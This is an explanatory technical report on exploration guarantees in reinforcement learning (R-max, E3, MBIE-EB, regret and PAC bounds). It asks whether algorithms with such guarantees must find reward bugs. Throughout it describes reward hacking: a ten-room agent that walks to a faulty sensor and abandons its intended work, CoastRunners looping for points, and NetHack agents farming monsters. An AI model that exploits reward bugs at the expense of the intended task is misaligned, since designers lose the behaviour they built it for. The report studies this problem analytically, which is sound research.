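# Provably efficient exploration and the discovery of reward bugs

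## What does an exploration guarantee promise, and what counts as a reward bug?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and acts again in the situation that results. Over time it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, control the plasma in fusion reactors and, more recently, write code and do mathematics. Most algorithms in everyday use have not been proved to end up behaving well. For a smaller family of algorithms, theorists have proved that in any environment of a given class, the agent will, with high probability, do nearly as well as possible after a limited amount of poor behaviour. These theorems are called exploration guarantees because the difficulty is in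 deciding how much the agent should try out before settling down.

The reward comes from a sensor, a piece of code or a person, and any of these can get it wrong. An exploration guarantee is a theorem about this reward, whether or not the reward is correct. The theorem's exact terms determine what it implies about mistakes in the reward, so they need to be defined.

### States, policies and values

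The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) defines an MDP by five parts: a finite set of S states; a finite set of A actions; a rule T(s′|s,a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward for each action in each state, with average R(s,a); and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. There are S × A possible pairs of a state and an action, called state-action pairs, and the simplest algorithms with guarantees keep separate records for each one.

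A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state s is the reward it brings in on average from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in s and then behaving optimally. Many papers drop the discount and divide time into episodes of H steps, and the agent returns to the start after each one. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses this setting, with ρ^π for the return of a policy, which is the total reward it earns in an average episode, and ρ* for the best return of any policy.

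At first the agent knows the states and actions but not the transition rule or the rewards, which it can learn about only by acting. It isn't given a representative set of examples. Kakade (2003) points out in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that the data an agent collects depend on its own actions, and that time spent improving its policy often takes away from time spent using it. An agent that exploits, always taking the action with the best record so far, may never learn that another action yields more reward, while one that keeps exploring forgoes reward it could have had. An algorithm with a guarantee must balance exploring and exploiting well enough in every environment of its class, including ones designed to defeat it.

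### Ten rooms in a row

A row of ten rooms can illustrate the definitions. Each episode starts in room 1 and lasts ten steps. The agent has two actions, "right" and "back". "Right" moves it to the next room. "Back" returns it to room 1 from any other room. In room 1, "back" instead does the work that the designers want done and gives a reward of 0.05. An agent that does this work for the whole episode gets a total reward of 0.5.

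Room 10 has a faulty sensor that gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes "right" there. The agent needs nine "rights" to get from room 1 to room 10 and a tenth to set off the sensor. That uses every step of the episode, so a single "back" puts the reward out of reach until the next one. Nothing on the route hints at the reward, since rooms 2 to 9 give none and every "right" forgoes the 0.05 that a step of work would have earned. An agent that chose between its two actions by tossing a coin would set off the sensor about once in 1,024 episodes. Yet ten "rights" in a row is the best policy for the reward as the agent receives it, because it earns 1 an episode, twice what the work earns.

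### Implemented and intended reward

In room 10 the sensor delivers a reward of 1, but the designers would have wanted it to deliver 0. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe the typical source of reward as an implemented reward function, a program running on a computer, and contrast it with the intended one. They also point out that the MDP framework assumes the designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Room 10 breaks that assumption. The implemented reward is the number the learning algorithm receives, whatever produced it, and the intended reward is the number the designers would have given had they foreseen every case.

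Other papers use different terms for this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses "observed reward" and "true reward". In one of its examples, which is close to the ten rooms, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "proxy reward" and "true reward", and treats the two sets of terms as equivalent.

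A reward bug is a state-action pair, or a sequence of them, where the implemented reward is much higher than the intended reward. The definition includes sequences because of cases like CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. A trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored about 20 percent higher than human players. The bug is the whole loop, since no single hit looks like an error and the designers would probably have accepted points for one. Something similar happened in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game so hard that rewarding only its final goal gives an agent nothing to learn from. Agents were usually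 trained on the game score instead, and many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the reward signal or the environment was flawed, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together make up the task. The distinction matters a lot for repairing the system but much less for an exploration guarantee, because a glitch in the game and an error in the scoring code both reach the algorithm as a state, an action and a numerical reward.

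The term "reward bug" covers only errors that set the implemented reward above the intended one. The implemented reward can also be too low. Such errors are real failures too, but an agent that learns from the implemented reward has no incentive to seek them out. In the extreme case, the one state that the designers value highly may have an implemented reward of 0, like every other state, and then the agent cannot find it, as Everitt and colleagues note in their 2017 paper.

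Two more properties of a bug affect what a theorem can imply about it. The first is whether the bug is reachable, meaning that some policy has a positive probability of triggering it from where the agent starts, in the time available. Theorists often assume that every state is reachable, as Skalse and colleagues do, but a short episode can make a bug unreachable. With nine steps instead of ten, no policy could trigger the faulty sensor in room 10.

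The other is the bug's gain, Δ, which is the best implemented return of any policy minus the best implemented return of a policy that never uses the bug. In the ten rooms this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gain is smaller than the sensor's error of 1 because an agent that goes to collect the erroneous reward gives up the 0.5 it could have earned by working. If working earned 0.1 per step, an episode spent working would also return 1, and the gain would be zero even though the sensor's error was the same.

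The gain involves only the implemented reward, while Skalse and colleagues use a criterion that also involves the intended reward. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the implemented return and lowers the intended return. The ten rooms meet this criterion because switching from working to walking right raises the implemented return from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the intended return from 0.5 to 0. Nearly all other pairs of reward functions meet it too. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is indifferent between all policies or the two rank all policies alike. Their criterion concerns whether some improvement in the implemented return could lower the intended return.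 They deliberately assume nothing about the path a learning algorithm takes or whether it ever reaches an optimum, which is the kind of information an exploration guarantee provides.

### Regret

One common form of guarantee limits regret, the total reward that the agent loses over a run by not having followed the best policy from the start. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret after T episodes is

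R(T) = (ρ* − ρ^π₁) + (ρ* − ρ^π₂) + … + (ρ* − ρ^π_T)

An agent that never improves loses the same amount every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A useful guarantee shows that regret grows more slowly, typically in proportion to √T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Regret also depends on the environment. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to fix a set of MDPs in advance and judge the algorithm by its worst-case regret over that set, so that doing well only in the environments its designers had in mind is not enough.

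The best current regret bounds are tight over many episodes but can be uninformative over few. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) reduces the leading term to √(SAK) for K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known limit for contextual bandits, a simpler problem in which actions don't affect later states. The bound also contains a fixed "burn-in" term of order S⁸A³, and it is not known whether this term can be removed. With ten rooms and two actions, S⁸A³ is 800 million. Regret in that example is at most 1 per episode, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is no better than the trivial bound of K until the agent has played about 800 million episodes. The burn-in term comes from making the bound independent of episode length. When the bound is allowed to grow with episode length, *Settling the Sample Complexity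 of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matches the best known lower bound for every number of episodes, with no burn-in.

### PAC-MDP

Another form of guarantee counts poor steps instead of adding up losses. It goes back to Kakade's thesis, and Strehl and colleagues give the version that later work relies on. Run an algorithm in an MDP and fix a tolerance ε. At each step t, compare the value of the algorithm's own policy from the current state s_t, with all the learning it has still to do, against the optimal value from the same state. The step is poor if

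V^(A_t)(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε

where A_t is the algorithm's policy at time t. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of poor steps over the entire, endless run. A step can bring no reward and still not be poor. An agent in room 5 that is on its way to the sensor earns nothing at that moment and is behaving optimally.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, for every ε above 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of poor steps stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). Strehl and colleagues call the algorithm efficient if its memory and its computation per step are also polynomial. The bound on poor steps does not depend on how long the algorithm runs, which Kakade considers crucial.

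The upper bound can be very large. For R-max, an algorithm that assumes any action it has tried too few times in a given state yields the maximum reward, Strehl and colleagues give a bound of order S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to 200 billion steps. They note that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for problems met in practice.

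The definition also places no limit on when the poor steps occur, or on how poor they are. A PAC-MDP algorithm has no separate training phase, unlike learners in the older theory of learning from examples, where the term PAC comes from, which make all their mistakes in training and then commit to an answer. Kakade adds that his guarantee covers only the states the agent visits, and does not imply that it has learned good behaviour everywhere. An agent could therefore perform almost perfectly for years in one part of its environment, arrive by a rare accident in a part it has never seen, and experiment there. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to watch the exploration in a test period and then deploy the result, because the theorem does not say when exploration will be over.

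Neither a PAC guarantee nor a regret bound proves that the agent will find the best policy. Dann and colleagues show that an algorithm can be PAC at tolerance ε and still be ε/2 worse than optimal in every episode. Many PAC algorithms do stop improving, because they are designed to stop learning once the policy is good enough. A regret bound limits only the total loss, so it does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. Because that limit keeps growing, an algorithm can satisfy it and still make mistakes infinitely often. Dann and colleagues note that in medicine this could mean giving the worst possible treatment to an unlimited number of patients.

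Dann and colleagues' own proposal, Uniform-PAC, closes both gaps. It requires a single polynomial bound on the number of poor episodes to hold for every tolerance simultaneously, again with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that meets this requirement converges to optimal policies with that probability, and they construct one, called UBEV. So "proved to find the best policy" is literally true of some algorithms, but true of the rest only up to a tolerance or on average.

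### Two ways of keeping score

All these definitions take their values and returns from the rewards the agent receives, so they measure performance in implemented reward. In the ten rooms this reverses the verdict that the designers would give:

| Policy, followed for 1,000 episodes | Implemented reward | Regret in implemented reward | Intended reward | Regret in intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
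| Work in room 1 at every step | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Ten "rights" in every episode | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

An agent that goes to the faulty sensor in every episode has zero regret. If it instead does exactly what its designers wanted, its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, which is how regret grows when an agent fails to learn.

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues instead defines regret in terms of intended reward, and proves that no algorithm can guarantee low regret without some assumption about the errors. If the intended rewards and the corruption can take any form, every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any algorithm could incur. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate, so that the observed rewards are identical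 in both. The agent must therefore behave identically in both, so the more intended reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

The ten-room building has a similar counterpart, with the same layout but a real prize in room 10, worth 1 to the designers. The agent would observe the same states and rewards in both buildings, so no amount of exploration would reveal which one it was in. The positive results in the 2017 paper all rely on extra information, such as knowing that certain states are free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are affected. The standard exploration guarantees use no such information and take the observed reward as given.

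Suppose a theorem shows that an algorithm finds the best policy for the implemented reward, and suppose that this policy exploits a bug. Does it follow that the algorithm finds the bug?

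## How does optimism drive an agent to what it has not tried?

Most algorithms with an exploration guarantee assume that an action they have never taken gives as much reward as any action possibly could. Researchers call this rule optimism in the face of uncertainty. It leads the agent to try the action, and the agent then either finds the reward or corrects its estimate. An agent in room 1, for example, has no evidence that room 10 contains any reward, and if it assumed that untried actions were worth nothing, it would work in room 1 for ever. Programmers had used optimism as a handy trick for years before Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) formally justified it in *R-max*.

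### R-max step by step

Brafman and Tennenholtz analyse an algorithm called R-max. The agent has to recognise which state it is in and know in advance the number of states and actions, the largest possible reward Rmax, and a planning length T.

1. **Start.** The agent adds to its model of the environment a fictitious state in which every action pays Rmax and leads back to the same state. It marks every real state-action pair as unknown. In the model, taking an unknown pair pays Rmax and leads to the fictitious state.
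2. **Plan.** The agent computes the policy that would earn the most over the next T steps if the model were true.
3. **Act.** It follows that policy for T steps, or until some pair becomes known, and records the rewards and next states.
4. **Update.** Once it has tried a pair m times, it marks the pair as known, replaces the fictitious transition with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

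The agent always takes the action its model rates best, without a separate exploration routine or any randomness. Early on, the model is wrong about nearly everything. The version that Strehl and colleagues analyse uses a discount factor and replaces the fictitious state with U(s,a), an upper bound on the true value of the state-action pair. It learns from only the first m tries of each pair.

### Why the agent must either earn or explore

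The proof rests on what Brafman and Tennenholtz call the implicit explore or exploit lemma. Let M be the real environment and M′ the optimistic model, and suppose for the moment that the model is exactly right about every known pair. Let π be the policy that is optimal in M′, and let p be the probability that π, followed for T steps in the real environment, reaches at least one unknown pair. Write U_M(π) for the average reward per step that π earns over those T steps in M, and Opt for the best average that any policy could earn there. For any α between 0 and 1, the lemma states that at least one of these holds:

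- U_M(π) ≥ Opt − α, so the agent is already doing nearly as well as possible
- p ≥ α/Rmax, so the agent has a real chance of learning something

The proof needs two inequalities. The model is at least as generous as the environment, because the two agree on known pairs and the model pays the maximum for everything else. The best policy in the model therefore scores at least as well there as the best real policy does in reality:

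U_M′(π) ≥ Opt

Next, compare the score of π in the model with its score in reality. A run of T steps that meets no unknown pair has the same probability and the same rewards in both. Only runs that meet an unknown pair can differ, and their average reward differs by at most Rmax, so

U_M′(π) − U_M(π) ≤ p·Rmax

Together these give U_M(π) ≥ Opt − p·Rmax. So if U_M(π) falls short of Opt by more than α, p must be at least α/Rmax.

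The agent cannot tell in advance whether it will explore or earn near-optimal reward, but it can explore only a limited number of times. A pair stays unknown for at most m visits, so the agent can make at most S × A × m visits to unknown pairs. Every stretch of T steps that falls short by more than α has at least an α/Rmax chance of including one of these visits. This argument assumes that the model is exactly right about known pairs. Brafman and Tennenholtz remove that assumption with a second lemma, which shows that small errors in the transition probabilities change the average reward only slightly. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max comes within 2ε of the best average reward in a number of steps polynomial in S, A, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

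The lemma concerns the chance of reaching at least one unknown pair. An optimistic agent does not necessarily try everything. It can be near-optimal without ever trying pairs that are so hard to reach that they would be worth little even at the maximum reward.

### Optimistic and random search in the ten rooms

In the ten rooms every action has a fixed outcome, so one try is enough to learn a pair and m can be 1. There are 20 pairs, so the agent can try a pair for the first time in at most 20 episodes. In every other episode it meets only known pairs. The model's forecast is then correct and at least as high as the best real return, so the agent is behaving optimally. After at most 20 episodes, therefore, the agent walks to the faulty sensor every time.

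The actual number is smaller, because the agent replans whenever it learns something and often tries several new pairs in one episode. How soon it reaches the sensor depends on how it breaks ties between two untried actions. Suppose it always picks "back" over "right":

| Episode | Pairs tried for the first time | Known pairs so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both actions in rooms 1 to 3, "back" in room 4 | 7 |
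| 2 | "Right" in room 4, both actions in room 5 | 10 |
| 3 | "Back" in room 6 | 11 |
| 4 | "Right" in room 6, "back" in room 7 | 13 |
| 5 | "Right" in room 7, "back" in room 8 | 15 |
| 6 | "Right" in room 8, "back" in room 9 | 17 |
| 7 | "Right" in room 9, "back" in room 10 | 19 |
| 8 | "Right" in room 10, which sets off the sensor | 20 |

In episode 3 the agent returns to room 1 with four steps left, too few to reach anything untried, so it works for those steps. At the start of episode 4 it again walks away instead of working, because the model assigns a reward of 1 per step from the first untried pair onwards, while working gives 0.05.

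If the agent instead breaks ties in favour of "right", it sets off the sensor in episode 1. It doesn't keep returning to the sensor yet, because "back" in room 1 is still untried. In the model, that action leads to ten steps at the maximum reward, for a total of 10, compared with the 1 that the agent has just earned. The agent needs several more episodes to check enough of the "back" actions before it returns to the sensor for good.

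The coin-tossing agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of setting off the sensor in each episode, so it has only about a 2 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 episodes. The gap widens quickly with distance. With 50 rooms and 50-step episodes, R-max explores in at most 100 episodes, while the coin-tossing agent needs about 10¹⁵ episodes on average to set off the sensor.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) give the general form of this comparison in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. In an environment with fixed outcomes, R-max needs at most S × A × T steps, which is 200 in the ten rooms. They also show that if exactly one sequence of T actions brings a reward, any algorithm must, in the worst case, try about half of the A^T possible sequences. The two results are compatible because the ten rooms have so few states. Every "back" returns the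 agent to a room it already knows, so what it learned there still applies. If each sequence of actions led somewhere new, the number of states would grow exponentially with T and R-max would have no advantage.

Oh and Iyengar (2018), in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested algorithms on a similar layout, a chain of states with a reward of 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right. Each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.2. They ran each algorithm for 10,000 steps and averaged its total reward over 300 runs. On a chain of 50 states, Q-learning that usually took the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one earned 2.98, so it can have collected the large reward at most a few times per run on average. Delayed Q-learning, an optimistic algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee, earned 532. Oh and Iyengar's own variant, which adds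 a bonus for actions that lead towards unfamiliar parts of the chain, earned 5,581 at its best setting. On a chain of 10 states the differences were much smaller (2,435, 4,325 and 7,090), and the variant's two weakest settings did worse than plain Delayed Q-learning. Algorithms with a PAC-MDP guarantee can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they learn.

Random exploration can be enough in many environments. Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables of states and transitions for 155 common benchmark environments, including Atari games. In about two-thirds of them, an agent would act optimally if, in every state, it took the action that does best on average when all later actions are random. This rule fails in the ten rooms. When later actions are random, "right" in room 1 leads to the sensor only once in 512 attempts, so "back" does better on average. Optimism helps most with bugs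 like this one, which an agent can reach only through a long and otherwise unrewarding sequence of actions.

### E3 chooses explicitly

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), a predecessor of R-max that gets the same kind of guarantee without assuming the best about the unknown. In a state it doesn't know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least there. After enough visits, the state counts as known. The agent then builds a model of only the known states, with a single extra state representing all the others.

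From a known state, the agent computes two plans. The exploitation plan maximises reward among the known states, with the extra state given a value of zero. The exploration plan ignores the real rewards and maximises the chance of reaching the extra state within T steps. The agent follows the exploitation plan if its return is close enough to the best possible, and the exploration plan otherwise.

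Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of the plans must be good. The best policy's return in the real environment has two parts, one from runs that stay among known states and one from runs that leave them. If the first part is nearly the whole return, the exploitation plan can earn it too. If the first part falls short of the whole by more than α, the second must be at least α. No run can return more than some maximum G, so the best policy must leave the known states with probability at least α/G, and the exploration plan can leave with at least that probability.

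Suppose an agent running E3 knows room 1 thoroughly and nothing else, and knows that the best return is 1. (The basic version of E3 takes the best return as an input, though Kearns and Singh later remove the need for it.) Its exploitation plan earns 0.5 by working. Because that falls short of 1, the agent leaves for the unknown rooms, even though the exploitation plan values them at zero. This suggests that optimism is only one way to do what the guarantee requires, which is to explore when the known rooms can't account for the return the agent is supposed to match.

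### Bonuses that shrink with every visit

R-max treats a pair as perfect until the m-th try and then switches to the observed average. A gentler form of optimism uses the observed average from the start and adds a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The idea comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. For each machine, the player calculates a range that very probably contains its true average, and then plays the machine whose range has the highest upper end. That machine is either close to the best available, if its range is narrow, or informative to play, if its range is wide.

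Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to environments with many states. Their simpler algorithm, MBIE-EB, computes its values from the equation

Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

Here R̂ and T̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies the agent has observed, the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. The last term is an exploration bonus that halves each time n(s,a) quadruples. Because each state-action pair's value includes this bonus and contributes to the values of the states that lead to it, an untried action far away can draw the agent through many rooms that give no reward.

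The constant β has to be large enough that, with high probability, Q̃ never drops below the true optimal value. Strehl and Littman prove that this holds for

β = (1/(1−γ)) · √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)

where m is the largest number of tries that the algorithm takes into account. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, δ = 0.1 and m equal to one million, β is about 31. The bonus is then 31 after one try, 3.1 after a hundred and 0.31 after ten thousand. No policy in such an environment can be worth more than 10, so for the first several tries the bonus alone exceeds anything the agent could possibly earn.

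MBIE-EB has the same worst-case bound as R-max up to logarithmic factors, but Strehl and Littman argue that it has a practical advantage. R-max has to try an unknown action m times before it updates its estimate of the action's value, while MBIE-EB can drop an action as soon as its optimistic value estimate falls below that of a better one. An agent using MBIE-EB therefore spends less time on actions that lead nowhere, but it also reaches a reward bug sooner.

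### The best known bounds

Algorithms with regret guarantees also use optimism. UCRL2, by Auer and colleagues, keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability, and follows the best policy for the most favourable environment within those ranges. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is of order DS√(AT). D is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest route. Strehl and colleagues object that the diameter may be hard to know in advance.

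UCBVI, by Azar and colleagues, works in episodes of H steps and adds bonuses while it plans. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) gives UCBVI's regret as √(H²SAT) up to logarithmic factors, where T is the total number of steps, and notes that this matches the lower bound. The same paper gives √(H³SAT) for an optimistic, model-free version of Q-learning. In the ten rooms, √(H²SAT) is about 141√K after K episodes. The agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 20,000 episodes.

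*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) reports that the best possible regret in discounted environments without episodes is of order √(SAT/(1−γ)³). In the episodic setting, the algorithm in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* needs no burn-in. The main open question there is whether theorists can also remove the burn-in term from the bound in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. Removing it would suggest that long chains of consequences make learning no harder, in the worst case, than in contextual bandits.

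Oh and Iyengar list MoRMax, a variant of R-max, as having the smallest bound known in 2018 on the number of poor steps in discounted environments, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Bound on poor steps | Ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R-max, MBIE-EB | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 200 billion |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 20 trillion |
| MoRMax | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 2 billion |

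### How loose the constants are

The 2002 paper gives an explicit formula for m, which it calls K₁:

K₁ = max( (4NT·Rmax/ε)³, −6 ln³(δ/(6Nk²)) ) + 1

with both terms rounded up, N the number of states and k the number of actions. With N = 10, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 4,000³, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰. The second term is only a few thousand for any ordinary δ. The agent would have to try each of the 20 pairs 64 billion times before it believed what it saw. At one step per second this would take about 40,000 years, in a building where a single try per pair is enough.

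Even this understates the problem, because Brafman and Tennenholtz measure ε in average reward per step and their theorem allows a shortfall of 2ε. In the ten rooms, the sensor averages 0.1 per step and the work averages 0.05, so at ε = 0.1 an agent that earned nothing would satisfy the theorem. ε must be below 0.025 to distinguish the sensor from the work, and at 0.025 K₁ is already about 4 × 10¹².

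Part of the excess comes from a shortcut in the proof. An average of K samples is usually accurate to within about 1/√K, but the proof uses only the weaker accuracy of 1/K^(1/3), which is where the cube comes from. At ε = 0.1, a sharper calculation would need tens of millions of samples per pair instead of tens of billions. The rest of the excess comes from covering every environment with ten states and two actions, including those where a tiny error in one transition probability ruins the whole plan. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of when an agent will find a bug. When outcomes are predictable, sending the agent to whatever might still give the most reward works just as well with a small m.

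### Pairs that an upper bound rules out

So far the agent has started with no information, so every untried pair looked perfect. Strehl and colleagues also analyse an agent that receives an upper bound U(s,a) for each pair in advance. They call U admissible if it is never below the pair's true optimal value, Q*(s,a). With no prior information, U is 1/(1−γ) for every pair. With better information, the R-max bound becomes

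Vmax³ · S · |{(s,a) : U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε}| / (ε³(1−γ)³)

up to logarithmic factors, where Vmax is a ceiling on U. The set in the middle contains the plausibly rewarding pairs, whose upper bound is at most ε below the best value available from that state. The bound counts only these. There may be as many as S × A of them or as few as S, about one action per state.

Strehl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, R-max never tries a pair outside this set. The agent always takes the action with the highest rating, and the top rating in a state stays above V*(s) − ε. A pair that starts below this value is never chosen, so its rating never changes. For Delayed Q-learning, the bound depends on the total amount by which U exceeds V*, so a U close to V* helps even when it doesn't rule out any pairs.

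The same reasoning applies in the ten rooms. An agent that takes "back" at any point has too few steps left in the episode to set off the sensor, so it can earn at most 0.5 from there. Suppose the designers give the agent this correct upper bound for "back" in every room, and a bound of 1 for "right". In the first episode, "right" has the higher rating in every room, so the agent walks straight to the faulty sensor and receives 1. It does the same in every later episode. Because it never takes "back" in room 1, it never does the work it was built for.

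## Must every algorithm with such a guarantee do the same?

R-max reaches the faulty sensor because it assigns the highest possible reward to whatever it hasn't tried. Choosing an algorithm with a similar guarantee but a different exploration rule may not avoid the sensor. E3, for example, values unknown rooms at zero and visits them anyway. The guarantee holds for a whole class of environments, which usually includes some that the agent can tell apart from the real one only by trying a particular action. An algorithm that never tries that action must do badly in one of them.

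### Two buildings that differ in one sensor

Let M be a ten-room building in which the sensor works, and M′ the building with the faulty one. The two have the same rooms, the same actions and the same rewards, except that "right" in room 10 pays 0 in M and 1 in M′. (No agent could tell the faulty building from the one with a real prize, but one visit to room 10 is enough to tell M from M′.)

Suppose the agent knows everything about the building except what the sensor pays. Its regret over 1,000 episodes depends on its behaviour as follows:

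| Behaviour | Regret in M (sensor pays 0) | Regret in M′ (sensor pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always work in room 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Always walk to room 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Walk to room 10 once, then do whatever paid more | 0.5 | 0 |

An algorithm that never goes to room 10 is perfect in M. But until the agent sets off the sensor, it sees the same states and rewards in both buildings, so it behaves the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if it randomises. If it never sets off the sensor in M, it also never sets it off in M′, where it loses 0.5 in every episode. It therefore has no guarantee over any class that contains both buildings.

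This argument does not depend on how the algorithm chooses its actions or on the sensor being faulty. Even in M, where there is nothing to find, the agent has to spend an episode checking, because an algorithm that skipped the check in M would also skip it in M′.

### The chance that a pair stays untried

An algorithm might still try the pair only with a tiny probability, or only after a very long time. A regret bound also limits both of these possibilities. The following derivation was written for this report and uses only elementary probability.

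Let x be a state-action pair, and let M and M′ be two environments in the class that differ only in the reward for x. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps. In M′, every policy that never takes x has a return at least Δ below the best. Suppose the algorithm's expected regret over K episodes is at most R(K) in every environment of the class, and let u be the probability that the agent has not tried x by the end of episode K. Then, in M as in M′,

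u ≤ (R(K) + H) / (KΔ)

1. **A policy that rarely takes x does badly in M′.** Take a policy that has probability q of taking x at some point in an episode. Change it so that, whenever it is about to take x, it takes another action and avoids x for the rest of the episode. The changed policy never takes x, so its return is at least Δ below the best. The two policies differ only in episodes where the original takes x, and their returns in those episodes differ by at most H. The original therefore earns at most Hq more than the changed policy, and its regret per episode is at least Δ − Hq.

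2. **Add up the regret before the first try.** Let u_k be the probability that x is still untried when episode k begins, and let f_k be the probability that the agent tries x for the first time in episode k. Count only the regret from episodes that begin with x untried. Regret is never negative, so ignoring the other episodes can only lower the total. By step 1, applied to whatever policy the agent is following in each episode, the expected regret in M′ is at least

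 Δ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K) − H(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

3. **The f's sum to at most 1**, because there is at most one first try.

4. **Each u_k is at least u**, because a pair that is untried after episode K was also untried at the start of every episode up to then. So R(K) ≥ KΔu − H, and rearranging gives the bound in M′.

5. **The bound carries over to M.** The agent's observations have the same distribution in both environments until it first tries x, so u is the same in both.

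If R(K) grows more slowly than K, the bound shrinks towards zero, so the probability that the agent has tried x approaches 1. How quickly the bound shrinks depends on R(K). In the ten rooms, R-max with m = 1 explores in at most 20 episodes and loses at most 1 in each, so its regret in M′ is at most 20. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the chance that the sensor is still untried is at most 60/K, or 6 percent after 1,000 episodes. The true chance is zero after 20 episodes, but the inequality uses only the size of the regret. UCBVI's general regret bound is about 141√K, ignoring constants and logarithms, which limits the chance to roughly 282/√K. This limit is above 1, and so uninformative, for the first 80,000 episodes, and falls to 1 percent only after 800 million.

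A PAC-MDP guarantee leads to a similar conclusion, but it doesn't limit how long the agent can take to try x. Suppose that in M′, from every state, any policy that avoids x is worth at least Δ less than the optimal policy, and take a tolerance ε below Δ. In a run where the agent never tries x, the probability that it will still do so must shrink towards zero. Its policy is therefore eventually worth almost the same as one that avoids x, which puts it more than ε below optimal at every step from then on. Under the guarantee, the probability of infinitely many such steps is at most δ. So the agent tries x with probability at least 1 − δ in M′, and therefore in M.

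### How many tries the worst case requires

In the ten rooms one try settles what a pair pays. When outcomes are random the agent must try the same pair repeatedly, and theorists have proved lower bounds on how often. The simplest setting is the slot-machine problem behind exploration bonuses, known as the multi-armed bandit. It has a single state, and each machine is an action, or arm. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, restate a standard result for N arms with payouts between 0 and 1. For every strategy there is some set of arms on which its expected regret after T plays is at least

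(1/20) · min{√(NT), T}

With ten arms and a million plays, this is about 158. Theorists call such a bound minimax, because it limits how well the best algorithm can do in its worst case. In the hard cases, each arm pays out with probability 1/2 or very slightly more, and the difference is chosen according to the number of plays.

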